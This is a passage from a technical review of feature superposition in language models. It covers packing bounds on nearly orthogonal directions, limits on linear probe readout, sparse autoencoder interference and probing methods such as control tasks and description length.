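Llama 2 7B, which has d = 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, is in the second class, with ε = 0.0645. Guha first applies the random-vector formula exp(dε²/C) with C = 8, a proven constant for the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, and gets 8.4 directions. To test whether this constant is too cautious, he generates 1,000 sets of random vectors for each combination of width and number of vectors, and keeps the set whose largest overlap is smallest. The formula fits these sets well with C = 3.029, which raises the count to 277. Because the vocabulary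 is more than 100 times as large, Guha concludes that training packs directions far more efficiently than random sampling does.

Guha starts from random unit vectors and adjusts them by gradient descent to reduce the sum of all overlaps, each raised to a power between 40 and 60. The largest overlaps dominate the sum at such high powers, so the procedure mainly pushes apart the pairs that overlap most. He repeats this for 13 widths from 32 to 4,096 and for 2,000 to 32,000 vectors, with at most 8,000 vectors at widths below 1,536.

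The random-vector formula fits these packings badly even with a new constant: its average error is about 975 per cent. Replacing ln m with ln(m/d) reduces the error to 7.9 per cent:

ε = √(C ln(m/d) / d), or m = d exp(dε²/C), with C = 1.293

The ratio m/d makes sense because the worst overlap should be 0 at m = d, where the vectors can all be orthogonal. Just above that point, the rule stays about 14 per cent above the Welch bound. A version with four fitted constants lowers the average error to 5.4 per cent. Guha uses this version to make estimates for individual models, such as about 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B.

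| Rule for d = 4,096 and ε = 0.0645 | Directions |
|---|---|
| Exactly orthogonal vectors, m = d | 4,096 |
| Random vectors, C = 8 | 8.4 |
| Random vectors, C = 3.029 | 277 |
| Optimised vectors, one fitted constant | 2.2 billion |
| Optimised vectors, four fitted constants | 40 million |

For optimised vectors with one constant, the published rule gives an exponent of 4,096 × 0.0645² / 1.293 = 13.18. The estimate is therefore 4,096 × exp(13.18), or about 2.2 billion.

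### Problems with the comparison and the fit

Both random-vector counts are smaller than 4,096, the number of mutually orthogonal directions that fit in a layer of this width. They therefore cannot be upper limits on how many nearly orthogonal directions the layer can hold, and a vocabulary that exceeds them is not surprising in itself.

A more serious problem is that the formulas require every pair to stay below ε, whereas a threshold at the mean plus two standard deviations normally leaves some pairs above it. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 512 million pairs. If their similarities followed a normal distribution, 2.3 per cent of them, or about 12 million pairs, would exceed the threshold. The 32,000 embeddings therefore do not have a worst overlap of 0.0645, and the comparison with 277 is not valid. Guha would exclude related tokens, since he does not count meaningful similarity against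 orthogonality. But the packing formulas cover all pairs, and in a normal distribution many unrelated pairs would also exceed the threshold.

Applying the same procedure to random embeddings confirms the problem. Their similarities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, so the estimated tolerance is 2/√d, or 0.031 for d = 4,096. Then dε² = 4, and the random-vector formula with C = 3.029 gives exp(4/3.029) = 3.7 directions, regardless of width or vocabulary size. An untrained vocabulary of 32,000 random vectors would exceed its "limit" by even more than the trained one does, so the shortfall is not evidence that training packs vectors more tightly than chance. Measured by estimated tolerance, the embeddings of Llama 2 7B overlap about twice as much as random ones.

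Guha also finds that wider models in the second class tend to have smaller tolerances. By the same calculation, random embeddings would show a trend in the same direction, since 2/√d falls with width. Guha suggests that wider models might give up some capacity for more reliable retrieval, and also considers a ceiling on useful features and differences in overall model size.

The packings are useful because they show that optimisation can do much better than random choice, but applying them to Llama 2 7B requires a large extrapolation. For 32,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the largest case in the experiment, both fitted rules give a worst overlap of about 0.025. Reaching the tolerance of 0.0645 at this width means extending the rules from 32,000 vectors to tens of millions or more. The two rules agree closely within the data but differ by a factor of 54 at the end of this extrapolation.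 A packing found by gradient descent shows only what is attainable, and a better one may exist, although Guha calls the result an upper bound.

The choice of two standard deviations matters even more. If the mean similarity in Llama 2 7B is close to 0, one standard deviation is about 0.032. The rule with four constants then gives 100,000 directions at one standard deviation, 40 million at two and 60 billion at three. Guha acknowledges that this makes absolute values unreliable and recommends using the measure to compare models. Comparisons are also sensitive to the tolerance. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B have the same width, but their tolerances of 0.0996 and 0.0441 give estimates of 8 × 10¹⁵ and 44 million. Guha attributes Llama 2 70B's value to peculiarities of its training or architecture.

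The main limitation for studying depth is that Guha measures a single tolerance per model, before the first layer. Since the width is also constant, the estimate is the same at every layer. He argues that the tolerance should carry over because embeddings and features share the same space, and because later layers also read that space through dot products, but he leaves testing intermediate layers to future work. His comparison of the two ends of the network gives some reason to doubt that the tolerance carries over. In models with separate input and output matrices, the two vectors for the same token are largely orthogonal, and the output vectors have a noticeably different distribution of similarities.

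Sparse autoencoders provide some evidence about overlaps inside the network. In *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025) use a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma that gives a tolerance of √(20 ln m / d) for m directions in d dimensions. For GPT-2-small and a dictionary with 16 directions per dimension, this is about 0.5. They report that the most strongly overlapping pair in trained dictionaries often exceeds this tolerance, and conclude that the dictionaries may be unreliable. But the lemma only guarantees that some set of m directions meets the tolerance. A model's features need not form such a set, and related features may overlap strongly for good reason.

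### Three directions at 120 degrees

Even a reliable count of directions would not be a count of readable features. The smallest example is three unit vectors in a plane at angles of 120 degrees:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Each pair has an overlap of 1/2, which is the Welch bound for three directions in two dimensions, so no other arrangement has a smaller maximum overlap. If each vector represents a feature with the value 0 or 1, probes along the three vectors return the values in the table.

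| Active features | Activation vector | Readings along w₁, w₂, w₃ |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |
| First | w₁ | 1, −1/2, −1/2 |
| First and second | −w₃ | 1/2, 1/2, −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

If at most one feature is active, a decoder that sets negative readings to zero recovers every value exactly. If two are active, it returns half of each value, though a threshold at 1/4 still detects both. If all three are active, the vectors add up to zero, so the activation vector is the same as when none is active. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder can distinguish these two cases.

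The same problem arises in every layer with more directions than dimensions, because some weighted sum of the directions, with weights that are not all zero, must equal zero. Adding these weights to the feature values leaves the activation vector unchanged. A small tolerance ε does not prevent this, but it means that any such sum must involve many features. Suppose the sum has n nonzero weights and c₁ is the largest in absolute value. In the dot product of the sum with w₁, the other n − 1 terms must cancel c₁, and each is at most ε|c₁| in size, so n − 1 ≥ 1/ε. The sum therefore needs at least three vectors for ε = 1/2, as in the example, and at least 17 for ε = 0.0645. The number of features that can be active at once thus matters as much as the overlap of each pair.

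Conversely, features can be readable without being nearly orthogonal. In the earlier tennis and golf example, the vector for "tennis or golf" has an overlap of 0.71 with both the tennis vector and the golf vector after rescaling. All three features are still readable because the combinations of values that would produce identical activations never occur. A packing count does not depend on which combinations occur, so the number of readable features can be smaller or larger than the number of nearly orthogonal directions.

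## How many features one linear readout can recover

Interference from active features adds up, so the number of readable features depends on how many are active at once, k, as well as on how much the features overlap. Garg and colleagues work out how wide a layer must be for one set of linear probes to read m features, whichever k of them are active.

### The requirement and the two bounds

Garg and colleagues split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that features combine by addition, and linear accessibility means that fixed probe vectors can read them back. They require the joint-recovery test from the introduction to hold, with tolerance ε, on every input with at most k active features, whose values lie between −1 and 1.

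They prove two bounds on the smallest width d at which some choice of representation and probe vectors meets this requirement:

- A width of order k² log m is enough.
- A width of order (k² / log k) log(m/k) is necessary.

Both bounds contain constants that depend on ε. The second also requires m > 5k³/ε², which is more than 20,000 features when ε = 0.5 and k = 10. Shi and colleagues state it for ε below 1/2, k between 2 and order log m, and sufficiently large m. Some limit on ε is necessary because a probe that always returns 0 meets the requirement when ε > 1.

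The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the width when k is fixed. Doubling k without changing the number of features requires roughly four times the width.

The calculations below use ε = 0.5. For yes-or-no features, this is the largest tolerance that keeps every reading below 1/2 when the feature is absent and above 1/2 when it is present.

### Proof that order k² log m is enough

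We can write and read each feature with the same vector, so that bᵢ = aᵢ. By the earlier union bound for random directions, there are m = exp(dμ²/4) unit vectors whose overlaps are all below μ.

Now let T be the set of active features, with at most k members. The reading of feature i is

aᵢ · x = zᵢ + Σ zⱼ (aᵢ · aⱼ), summed over the other features j in T

The sum has at most k terms, each smaller than μ in absolute value, so the error is below kμ. Choosing μ = ε/k keeps it below ε for every feature and every set T at once. The number of features is then

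m = exp(dε²/4k²)

or, solved for the width, d = (4k²/ε²) ln m. This proves the first bound.

For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.5, the formula becomes exp(256/k²). It guarantees about 9 million features for k = 4, 28,000 for k = 5 and 13 for k = 10. From k = 6 onward, the guarantee is useless because it falls below 4,096, the number of features that orthogonal vectors can store without interference for any k.

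Arranging the vectors better than at random extends the guarantee to larger k. Guha's optimised packings put 32,000 vectors into 4,096 dimensions with a largest overlap of about 0.025, which keeps kμ below 0.5 up to k = 19. But when features far outnumber the 4,096 dimensions, the Welch bound keeps the largest overlap at or above about 1/64, so this argument cannot guarantee recovery beyond about k = 32. As Shi and colleagues point out, this is a limit on one method of proof and does not rule out a better readout, such as one whose probe vectors differ from the representation vectors.

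### Why no arrangement does much better

The lower bound covers every choice of representation and probe vectors. Put the products Mᵢⱼ = bᵢ · aⱼ into an m × m matrix, so that row i lists the response of probe i to each feature. The rank of M is at most d because the vectors have only d coordinates. Its diagonal entries exceed 1 − ε, since each probe must respond to its own feature when nothing else is active. The proof shows that if d is too small, some row must contain too many large entries:

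1. Alon's rank bound, published in 2003, applies to n × n matrices with ones on the diagonal and all other entries smaller than η in absolute value, where η lies between 1/√n and 1/2. Such a matrix has a rank of at least order log n / (η² log(1/η)). Garg and colleagues apply this to every group of m/(4k + 1) features, with η close to ε/k. If d is below the stated bound, each group contains two features of which one disturbs the other's reading by more than ε/k.
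2. Draw a graph with one point per feature and a line between any two features that disturb each other this much. Every group of m/(4k + 1) points contains at least one line. By Turán's theorem, a graph with this property has so many lines that some probe must respond by more than ε/k to at least 2k other features.
3. At least k of these 2k responses have the same sign. On an input where exactly those k features are active, the probe's reading is further than ε from 0, although its own feature is absent. This violates the requirement.

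Alon's bound has an unspecified constant, so this proof gives no number for a width of 4,096, but a cruder calculation does. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) uses a standard argument to show that the Welch bound on the average squared overlap also holds when probe and representation vectors differ. If we rescale each row of M so that its diagonal entry is 1, the squares of the other entries in some row add up to at least m/d − 1.

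At ε = 0.5, the k largest of these entries must add up to less than 1 in absolute value. The k-th largest is therefore below 1/k, and so is every smaller one, which means that the squares in the whole row add up to less than 1 + m/k². Together, the two conditions give

m/d − 1 < 1 + m/k²

For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, this fails at k = 65, so no linear readout can meet the requirement if more than 64 features can be active in any combination.

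### Representation and probe vectors at right angles

The requirement concerns only the products bᵢ · aⱼ, which leaves the vectors themselves a surprising amount of freedom. Garg and colleagues construct a readout in which each feature's representation and probe vectors are nearly orthogonal, while the representation vectors of different features point in almost the same direction. A simplified version sets aside two coordinates. Let c₁, …, cₘ be nearly orthogonal unit vectors in the other d − 2 dimensions, and set

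aᵢ = (cᵢ, 3, 0) and bᵢ = (cᵢ, 0, 3)

The extra coordinates contribute nothing to the dot product between a probe vector and a representation vector, so bᵢ · aⱼ = cᵢ · cⱼ. The readings are the same as if cᵢ were both the representation vector and the probe vector for feature i. But the cosine similarity between aᵢ and bᵢ is 1/10, an angle of 84 degrees, and the cosine similarity between the representation vectors of two different features is about 0.9.

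Representation vectors can therefore overlap without interfering. In this example, the overlap comes from a component that all features share and that the probes ignore, much like the common component in Guha's token embeddings. The construction is also relevant to sparse autoencoders, which use one set of vectors to read features and another to rebuild the activations. The two sets often differ, and Garg and colleagues argue that neither gives a feature's one true direction.

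This freedom requires longer vectors. The vectors above have length √10, and the probe triples any error in the last coordinate. If no vector is longer than γ, the similarity between aᵢ and bᵢ must be at least (1 − ε)/γ². When γ is close to 1 and the tolerance ε is small, the two directions nearly coincide.

### Adding a threshold or a bias

Many features are either present or absent, so a probe only has to place its reading on the correct side of a threshold. This is easier than returning the value, but Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for it, up to constants, when k < √m. The proof rescales each probe so that it reads exactly 1 when its own feature occurs alone. The threshold must then be below 1 for the probe to detect that feature. If d is too small, the argument with Alon's and Turán's theorems shows that k other features each add more than 1/k to a probe's reading. When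 all k are present, the reading exceeds 1, and therefore the threshold, even if the probe's own feature is absent.

A bias only moves the threshold. A ReLU or any other increasing function applied to the reading keeps readings in the same order, so it cannot separate inputs that the weighted sum leaves mixed. This is consistent with the one-dimensional example, where a ReLU raised R² from 0.5 to 0.99, because the ReLU still failed when both features were active and the bound counts every failure, however rare.

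Borobia and colleagues give the exact worst-case limit for a single feature in a given arrangement. No threshold can work if some average of activation vectors with the feature equals some average of activation vectors without it. The number of active features, k, at which this first happens depends on the ways to write the feature's representation vector aᵢ as a weighted sum of the others, with weights between −1 and 1. Each weighting gives a value, which is the larger of the sum of its positive weights and 1 plus the sum of the absolute values of its negative weights. The feature is readable as long as k is below the smallest of these values. For the three directions at 120 degrees, the only weighting is w₁ = −w₂ − w₃, which gives 1 + 2 = 3. A threshold therefore works with up to two active features and fails with three, which matches the table of readings for that example.

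All these limits assume linear representation. Garg and colleagues leave open what linear probes can read if earlier layers arrange the features in some other way. With exact arithmetic, the limit on m can disappear. Assign each feature a different number tᵢ, and let the layer compute the coefficients of the polynomial

p(t) = δ − the product of (t − tⱼ)² over all active features j

For a small enough δ > 0, p(tᵢ) is positive if feature i is active and negative if it is not. Since p(tᵢ) is a sum of the coefficients weighted by 1, tᵢ, tᵢ² and so on, a linear probe with those weights and a threshold at 0 can read feature i, and this holds for every feature. The polynomial has at most 2k + 1 coefficients, so a width of 2k + 1 is enough for any number of features. However, the margins shrink rapidly as features are added, and rounding errors would soon exceed them.

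### Decoders that use sparsity

Compressed sensing is the study of how to recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a few weighted sums of its entries. Its decoders do more than take a weighted sum of the activations. Basis pursuit, for example, finds the list of values z′ with the smallest sum of absolute values among all lists that would produce the observed activation vector. With suitable representation vectors, such as random ones, a width of order k log(m/k) is enough for it to recover every input with at most k active features exactly.

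In the example with three directions at 120 degrees, the three vectors add up to zero. If only the first feature is active, the lists that produce the same activation vector are therefore (1 + t, t, t) for any number t. The sum of absolute values is smallest at t = 0, so basis pursuit returns the correct list, (1, 0, 0). If the first two features are active, basis pursuit fails because (0, 0, −1) produces the same activation vector as (1, 1, 0) and has a smaller sum of absolute values.

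Basis pursuit has to fit the whole activation vector at once, whereas a linear probe responds to each active feature separately. The difference in how many dimensions they need grows with k, the number of active features. For a million features with 50 active, k log(m/k) is about 500, while the linear bounds (k²/log k) log(m/k) and k² log m are about 6,300 and 34,500. These figures leave out the constants, but they suggest that a layer with 4,096 dimensions could hold far more combinations than linear probes can read.

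Later layers can also read features nonlinearly. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) cites a proof that transformers can perform this kind of iterative decoding. Trained models may therefore store features that linear probes and standard sparse autoencoders cannot recover, because these methods read each feature with a single weighted sum.

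### Random combinations of active features

The bounds so far hold for every combination of k active features, including the most damaging one. Suppose instead that the representation vectors are random directions and that k yes-or-no features are active without any regard to how their vectors overlap. An inactive feature then receives the reading

aᵢ · x = the sum of k random overlaps

Each overlap averages 0 and has a variance of 1/d, so the reading has a variance of k/d. For k = 50 and d = 4,096, its standard deviation is √(50/4,096) = 0.11. A threshold at 0.5 is 4.5 standard deviations away. The tail bound for a single random overlap changes accordingly:

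P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−dε²/2k)

At ε = 0.5 the right-hand side is 2 exp(−d/8k). Adding it up over m features gives a bound on the probability δ that at least one feature is misread on a given input. Solved for m, this gives

m = (δ/2) exp(d/8k)

Vompa proves this for any fixed set of active features and any values between −1 and 1. At k = 50 the exponential is 28,000, so the formula allows on the order of ten thousand features. The formula is conservative. For ten thousand features, it gives a failure probability of at most 0.71, while a normal distribution with the same variance gives about 0.03.

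| Active features k | Any combination, exp(256/k²) | Random combination, exp(512/k) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 million | 4 × 10⁵⁵ |
| 5 | 28,000 | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| 10 | 13 | 2 × 10²² |
| 50 | 1 | 28,000 |
| 100 | 1 | 167 |

The figure of 28,000 appears twice because the exponents match when the typical k is twice the square of the worst-case k, and 50 is twice the square of 5. Random vectors that guarantee correct readings for any 5 active features therefore usually give correct readings for 50.

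Vompa's probability is over random draws of the vectors for one set of active features, whereas a trained model has fixed vectors and varying inputs. But if the failure rate over both vectors and inputs is δ, at least half of the draws of the vectors have a failure rate of 2δ or less across inputs. Vompa also reports 40,000 trials for each combination of settings, with widths from 64 to 512, up to 4,096 features, and 2 to 24 active features. The normal-distribution estimate approached the measured failure rate as failures became rare.

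In a random combination of k features, positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, so the total grows with √k. In the worst combination, all k overlaps are large and have the same sign, so the total grows with k. Among 28,000 features with random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the nine that overlap most with a given probe are enough to push its reading past 0.5. Fifty features chosen at random do so about 3 times in a million.

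*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) finds the same gap for yes-or-no features read through a bias and a ReLU. For random combinations, the readout identifies the active features for k up to order d/log m, provided the vectors have small overlaps and cover all dimensions nearly evenly. If the readout must work for every combination, k can reach only order √(d/log m) with random vectors, or order √d with special arrangements in which all overlaps are equal in size.

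Non-linear decoders also lose much of their advantage in the typical case. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on Sparsity Pattern Recovery* (Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal, 2008) proves that any method needs order k log(m − k) random noisy measurements to find the active features. Choosing the features whose vectors correlate most strongly with the measurements already achieves this order, so more complex methods can improve only the constant.

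Noise and unequal feature values reduce the number of features a linear probe can recover. Noise with variance σ² in each coordinate raises the variance of a reading to k/d + σ². If the noise vector is as long as the sum of the 50 representation vectors, the variance doubles, the exponent halves and the estimate drops from 28,000 to 167. Weak features are affected most because they need a lower threshold. If one feature has the value 0.2 and the other 50 have the value 1, a threshold of 0.1 is less than one standard deviation above zero, and the probe falsely detects the weak feature on about 18 per cent of the inputs without it. Vompa reports that feature values in language models fall off steeply from the strongest to the weakest.

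### Scores for a single probe

A probe's score on held-out texts is an average over the feature combinations that occur in those texts, so the typical case is the better model of such a score. The typical case is still stricter than the usual practice, because it requires all m features to be read correctly on the same input. The error rate of one probe along a random direction depends on k/d and not on m. At d = 4,096, it is about 3 in a million for k = 50, 1.2 per cent for k = 200 and 7.6 per cent for k = 500.

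Even when each probe is highly accurate, false alarms can add up if features are rare. With k = 50 active features per input, probes for m candidate features produce about 0.000003 × m false alarms per input. For 17 million candidate features, that is about 50 false alarms, as many as there are active features. A test set in which half of the texts have the feature would not reveal this.

Scoring by R² gives a much lower ceiling. Suppose the features are uncorrelated, and scale them to have a variance of 1. If A is the matrix whose columns are the representation vectors, the best linear probe for feature i explains the share

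hᵢ = aᵢ · (AAᵀ)⁻¹aᵢ

of its variance. These shares add up to d whenever the vectors span all d dimensions, because their sum is the trace of (AAᵀ)⁻¹AAᵀ, the d × d identity matrix. The average R² is therefore d/m, regardless of sparsity. In the one-dimensional example with two features, it was 1/2. Shi and colleagues state the same limit as a total squared error of at least m − d, and they note that probes along the representation vectors themselves can do worse by a factor of m/d.

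For 28,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the average R² is only 0.15, but with 50 features active, a threshold at 0.5 almost always tells correctly whether a feature is active. Each feature is active on 0.18 per cent of inputs, so its value has a standard deviation of 0.04. The interference has a standard deviation of 0.11, which is large compared with the feature's standard deviation but small compared with the distance to the threshold. The number of features with high R² can therefore be very different from the number with high detection accuracy in the same layer.

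Some features tend to be active together in real text, which can help or harm a probe. Prieto and colleagues trained small autoencoders to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appear in a Wikipedia passage. The compressed vectors for "December" and "Christmas" overlapped positively, so the presence of one word helped in reading the other correctly. A probe that benefits from such an overlap scores well on ordinary text but, as Vompa notes, may be less reliable on an unusual combination such as "Christmas in July". A good average score therefore does not show that the probe will work on combinations missing from the test set.

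### The same ceiling at every layer

The bounds depend on d, m, k and ε. The width d is the same after every layer of a transformer, so for a given k and ε the bounds put the same limit on the number of features at every layer. Activation vectors have larger norms in deeper layers, but this does not raise the limit. Multiplying a vector by a constant scales signal and interference equally, so only the threshold has to change.

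If linear probes can read more features at one layer than at another, the layers must differ in which features have been written, how many are active at once (k), or how the feature vectors are arranged. The number active at once has a large effect. For random directions at d = 4,096, the typical estimate of how many features a probe can read, exp(512/k), falls from 360,000 at k = 40 to 28,000 at k = 50 and 5,100 at k = 60. Since earlier layers' contributions stay in the residual stream until a later layer cancels them, k could rise with depth even if each layer adds only a few features.

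The ceiling applies when any k features can occur together, or when features occur in random combinations. The number of correlated features recovered can exceed it, as with "tennis or golf", because their values vary along fewer directions than there are features. The number of successful probes at a layer can therefore exceed the ceiling without contradicting the theory.

### Overlaps in trained codes

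The dictionaries of sparse autoencoders provide estimates of a trained model's feature directions, which can be used to measure how well the model arranges its features. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 released sets of directions, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the output matrices of MLPs in a hybrid model that combines convolution and attention. The sets range in width from 576 to 4,096 and contain between 4.5 and 85 directions per dimension.

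For each set, they calculated the average squared interference of the best linear probes and divided it by the theoretical minimum, (m − d)/(d(m − 1)). The best probe that responds to feature i with exactly 1 picks up a total squared interference of 1/hᵢ − 1 from the other features, where hᵢ is the share of explained variance defined above. These shares add up to d, so the ratio is 1 when they are all equal and rises as they become more uneven.

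| Set of directions | Interference relative to the minimum |
|---|---|
| Random directions, 7 sets of matching size | 1.0000 to 1.0005 |
| Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised model | 1.0038 to 1.0065 |
| 40 released sets | 1.0055 to 1.2018 |

Every released set had more interference than a random set of directions of the same shape. A ratio near 1 is therefore not evidence that training has produced an efficient arrangement. Borobia and colleagues illustrate this with a code that repeats the same d orthogonal directions several times. Its ratio is exactly 1, but no decoder can identify which of the features that share a direction is active.

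The comparison with a randomly initialised model suggests the excess comes from what the trained model represents. Autoencoders were trained by the same recipe on a trained and an untrained copy of SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, and those for the trained copy had more interference at all ten layers compared. This is the only such pair in the study. The measure also includes dictionary directions that never activate on real text, which can change the ratio without affecting the model.

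An excess of up to 20 per cent is small next to the effect of k, and it is concentrated in features with a small hᵢ. If it raised the variance of every reading equally, it would lower the typical estimate at k = 50 from 28,000 to about 5,000. Most features lose less than that, and a few lose more. Worst-case reading is also harder. In each released set, at least one feature becomes unreadable by any threshold at somewhere between 13 and 45 active features. This guaranteed failure comes 4 to 40 active features earlier than it does for random directions of the same shape.

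A dictionary whose average squared overlap is close to the minimum can also contain clusters of similar directions. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) shows that the share of pairs with an overlap of at least τ cannot exceed that average divided by τ². For a dictionary with 16 directions per dimension and the smallest possible average, this limit still allows each feature to overlap by 0.5 or more with 60 others.

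The arrangement of directions can matter more than width. The clearest evidence comes from small networks, where Borobia and colleagues could vary the training objective. They trained 400 networks with widths up to 400. Networks trained with an L² loss, which penalises squared errors, had 18.6 to 32.3 times the minimum interference, and their worst-case limit fell to one active feature. With an L⁴ loss, which penalises large errors more heavily, interference was 1.0002 times the minimum and the limit reached 10.5 active features at a width of 400. The advantage over untrained directions shrank from 42 to 18 per cent as width increased.

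In the released sets, interference varied more between layers than with dictionary size. For Pythia-160m, increasing the dictionary from 5.3 to 85.3 directions per dimension raised the interference ratio only from 1.067 to 1.073. In Qwen3-8B, the ratio was 1.20 at layer 17 and 1.02 at the last layer, and the other two Qwen suites also peaked in the middle layers. The lowest value was at layer 3 in SmolLM2-135M and at the second-deepest layer measured in the hybrid model. The arrangement of features changes with depth, but not in the same direction in every model family.

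## Counting features with a catalogue of probes

The ceilings above depend on how many features are active at once and how the model arranges them, and researchers know neither for a trained model. A more direct way to estimate how many features linear probes can read is to list candidate features, fit a probe for each one and count the probes that succeed.

### The procedure

1. Choose a list of candidate features and label a set of inputs for each.
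2. Fit one linear probe per feature at every layer. A list of 1,000 features and a model with 32 layers require 32,000 probes.
3. Score every probe on held-out inputs.
4. Subtract the score that the same kind of probe reaches on a control.
5. Discount features that other features on the list already predict.
6. At each layer, count the features whose remaining score exceeds a threshold chosen in advance.

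The threshold has to account for the number of candidate features. If 5 per cent of meaningless candidates pass it, 1,000 of them produce about 50 false successes at every layer.

The count is a lower bound because the list contains only features that someone thought of and could label. A probe may also miss a readable feature because it had too few training examples. But the bound holds only if steps 4 and 5 work, since false successes and duplicates raise the count.

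A short list of features may not show any difference between layers or models. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) tests six yes-or-no features, such as whether a text is in French or contains code, with 2,000 positive and 2,000 negative examples of each. The probes read layer 12 of a large model and of narrower models trained to imitate it. All six features remained readable at a width of 128, and accuracy changed by 1.27 percentage points on average. The count is therefore six at every width tested, although the theoretical maximum rises steeply with width.

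Estimating a total requires a random sample of candidates from a defined population. If 700 of 1,000 randomly drawn candidates passed, about 70 per cent of that population would be readable, give or take 3 points. Researchers usually pick properties they expect a model to represent, so the success rate on their lists is weak evidence about features in general.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can predict a property by reading something simpler, such as which word is present. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred. A probe can predict these tags only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control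 task.

The table gives their results, in per cent, for the first contextual layer of ELMo.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger non-linear probe gained 0.1 points on the real tags and memorised most of the random ones. Limiting a probe's size barely reduced its accuracy on the real tags.

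Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. On ELMo's second contextual layer, the linear probe's accuracy fell to 96.6 per cent but its selectivity rose to 31.4. The rise came entirely from the control task, where accuracy on the random tags fell from 71.2 to 65.2 per cent. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to extract from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely on other information. For grammatical relations, however, their simplest probe did better on the first layer in both accuracy (89.7 against 84.5 per cent) and, narrowly, selectivity (6.7 against 6.2).

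A count based on selectivity could thus rise with depth even if no feature became easier to read. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task drops substantially when the probed model has random weights, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. Subtracting it lowers a layer's score for keeping word identity, which is itself a readable feature. Pimentel and colleagues also object that the control task is unlike natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same tag everywhere, so the best model for the task only memorises.

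Some studies assign random labels to whole texts instead of words. Nothing a probe memorises then helps it on held-out texts, so its expected accuracy there is the same as guessing. This control measures statistical noise, as Jalal-Kamali's shuffled labels do, but it does not detect shortcuts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes control tasks as random labels on inputs and treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. But when labels are shuffled across texts, a probe for sports articles that only detects the word "match" would also have high selectivity.

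Random labels can measure a shortcut only if they follow it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such labels to test probes that predict success on a task from the model's hidden states. Success rates vary by position in the text, so a probe could score well by detecting the position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. A second shuffles the real labels within each position, which preserves the position's success rate but breaks the link with individual questions. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average AUC margin of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one.

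### Probes on untrained networks

Fitting the same probes to a network with random weights shows how much the input and the architecture contribute without training. Hewitt and Liang placed an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word representations. A linear probe on this network tagged parts of speech with 96.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 96.6 per cent on ELMo's trained second layer. Training seems to have added almost nothing to accuracy, but selectivity was only 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on the trained layer, so the two probes probably reached similar accuracy in different ways.

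Whether to subtract this baseline depends on what the count is for. A feature that a probe can read from an untrained network is still readable, so it belongs in a count of all the features readable at a layer. Subtracting the baseline gives the number of features that became readable through training.

### Description length

Two layers can give equally accurate probes even if one of them needs many more training examples. Voita and Titov capture this difference in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). Suppose a sender knows the labels and a receiver has only the activations. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. The online code works as follows:

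1. The two agree on a type of probe and a training procedure. The sender transmits the first block of labels at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of classes.
2. Both fit the probe to all labels sent so far.
3. The sender encodes the next block with the probe's predictions. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the receiver has every label.

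If the first block contains t₁ labels, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | activations, probe fitted to earlier blocks)

where the sum runs over all labels after the first block. Take 800 yes-or-no labels, half of them "yes", and two layers with the following invented costs per label:

| Labels sent | Probe fitted to | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | No labels | 1 bit | 1 bit |
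| 101–200 | 100 labels | 0.5 bits | 0.9 bits |
| 201–400 | 200 labels | 0.3 bits | 0.6 bits |
| 401–800 | 400 labels | 0.2 bits | 0.2 bits |
| Total | | 290 bits | 390 bits |

The final probe does equally well on both layers. At 0.2 bits per label, it typically gives the correct answer a probability of 0.87. Layer B's labels still take 100 more bits to encode because its probe learned more slowly. Without the activations, the labels would take 800 bits. If every input had its own random label, they would take at least 800 bits on average even with the activations, so the method penalises memorisation without a separate control.

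Voita and Titov tested the method on Hewitt and Liang's data, using a probe with two hidden layers whose selectivity had been only 4.2. They argue that description length, unlike selectivity, does not require researchers to tune the probe's size.

Rare features need a lower baseline than one bit per label. A feature true of 1 per cent of texts has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so a code based only on this frequency is already about 12 times shorter than that. A count should include the feature only if the activations shorten the code further.

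### Correlated features and conditional probing

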